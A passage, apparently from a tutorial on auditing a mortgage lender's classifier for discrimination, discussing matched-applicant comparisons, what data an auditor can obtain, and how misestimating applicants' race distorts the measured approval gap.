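Using the same matches to audit the lenders' original decisions would be harder. Public mortgage records show whether the lender approved the loan but not whether the borrower repaid it. If an auditor requires matched applicants to have the same recorded outcome, every refused applicant gets a refused partner, so no pair can reveal unequal treatment. The auditor would have to drop that requirement. The public records also leave out credit scores, so matched applicants with the same income and loan amount could have very different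 credit histories.

Suppose the auditor solves these problems and finds two applicants with nearly identical finances but different decisions. The lender must have responded to some difference between them, which could be their group, a proxy, or a legitimate feature that the auditor didn't match. If the auditor can query the classifier, changing one field at a time will show which. If the two applicants instead received the same decision, the match shows only that the lender treated these two people alike. Our refused applicant and a group 1 member with a score of 52 would be such a pair, whichever explanation of the records is true.

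### What an auditor can obtain

The choice of comparator often depends on what data the auditor can get.

| Test | Queries to the classifier | Past applications | Past decisions | Group labels | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute flip or name swap | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Comparison of approval rates | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Situation testing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
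| Counterfactual situation testing | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transport matching with constructed counterparts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

An auditor who can query the classifier and already has a counterpart can submit that counterpart without looking for neighbours. But queries don't show what happened to real applicants, especially if employees can overrule the classifier or the bank has since changed it.

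Records of past decisions include those changes and interventions, but they cover only people who applied and may contain few people close to the counterpart. The k nearest members of the other group could then be quite different from the counterpart they are supposed to represent. Alvarez and Ruggieri suggest setting a maximum distance, which would leave some complainants without a test group.

Group labels are often the hardest data to get. American mortgage lenders have to collect and report applicants' race, but federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about it for other consumer loans. Auditors sometimes estimate race from surnames and addresses. If they misclassify a random 20% of our lender's applicants and the two groups are the same size, the measured gap in approval rates falls from 34 points to about 20. Errors from using addresses probably aren't random. If the auditor assigns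 members of group 0 who live in richer areas to group 1, and they score higher than the rest of group 0, the lender could seem to treat the groups more unequally than it does.
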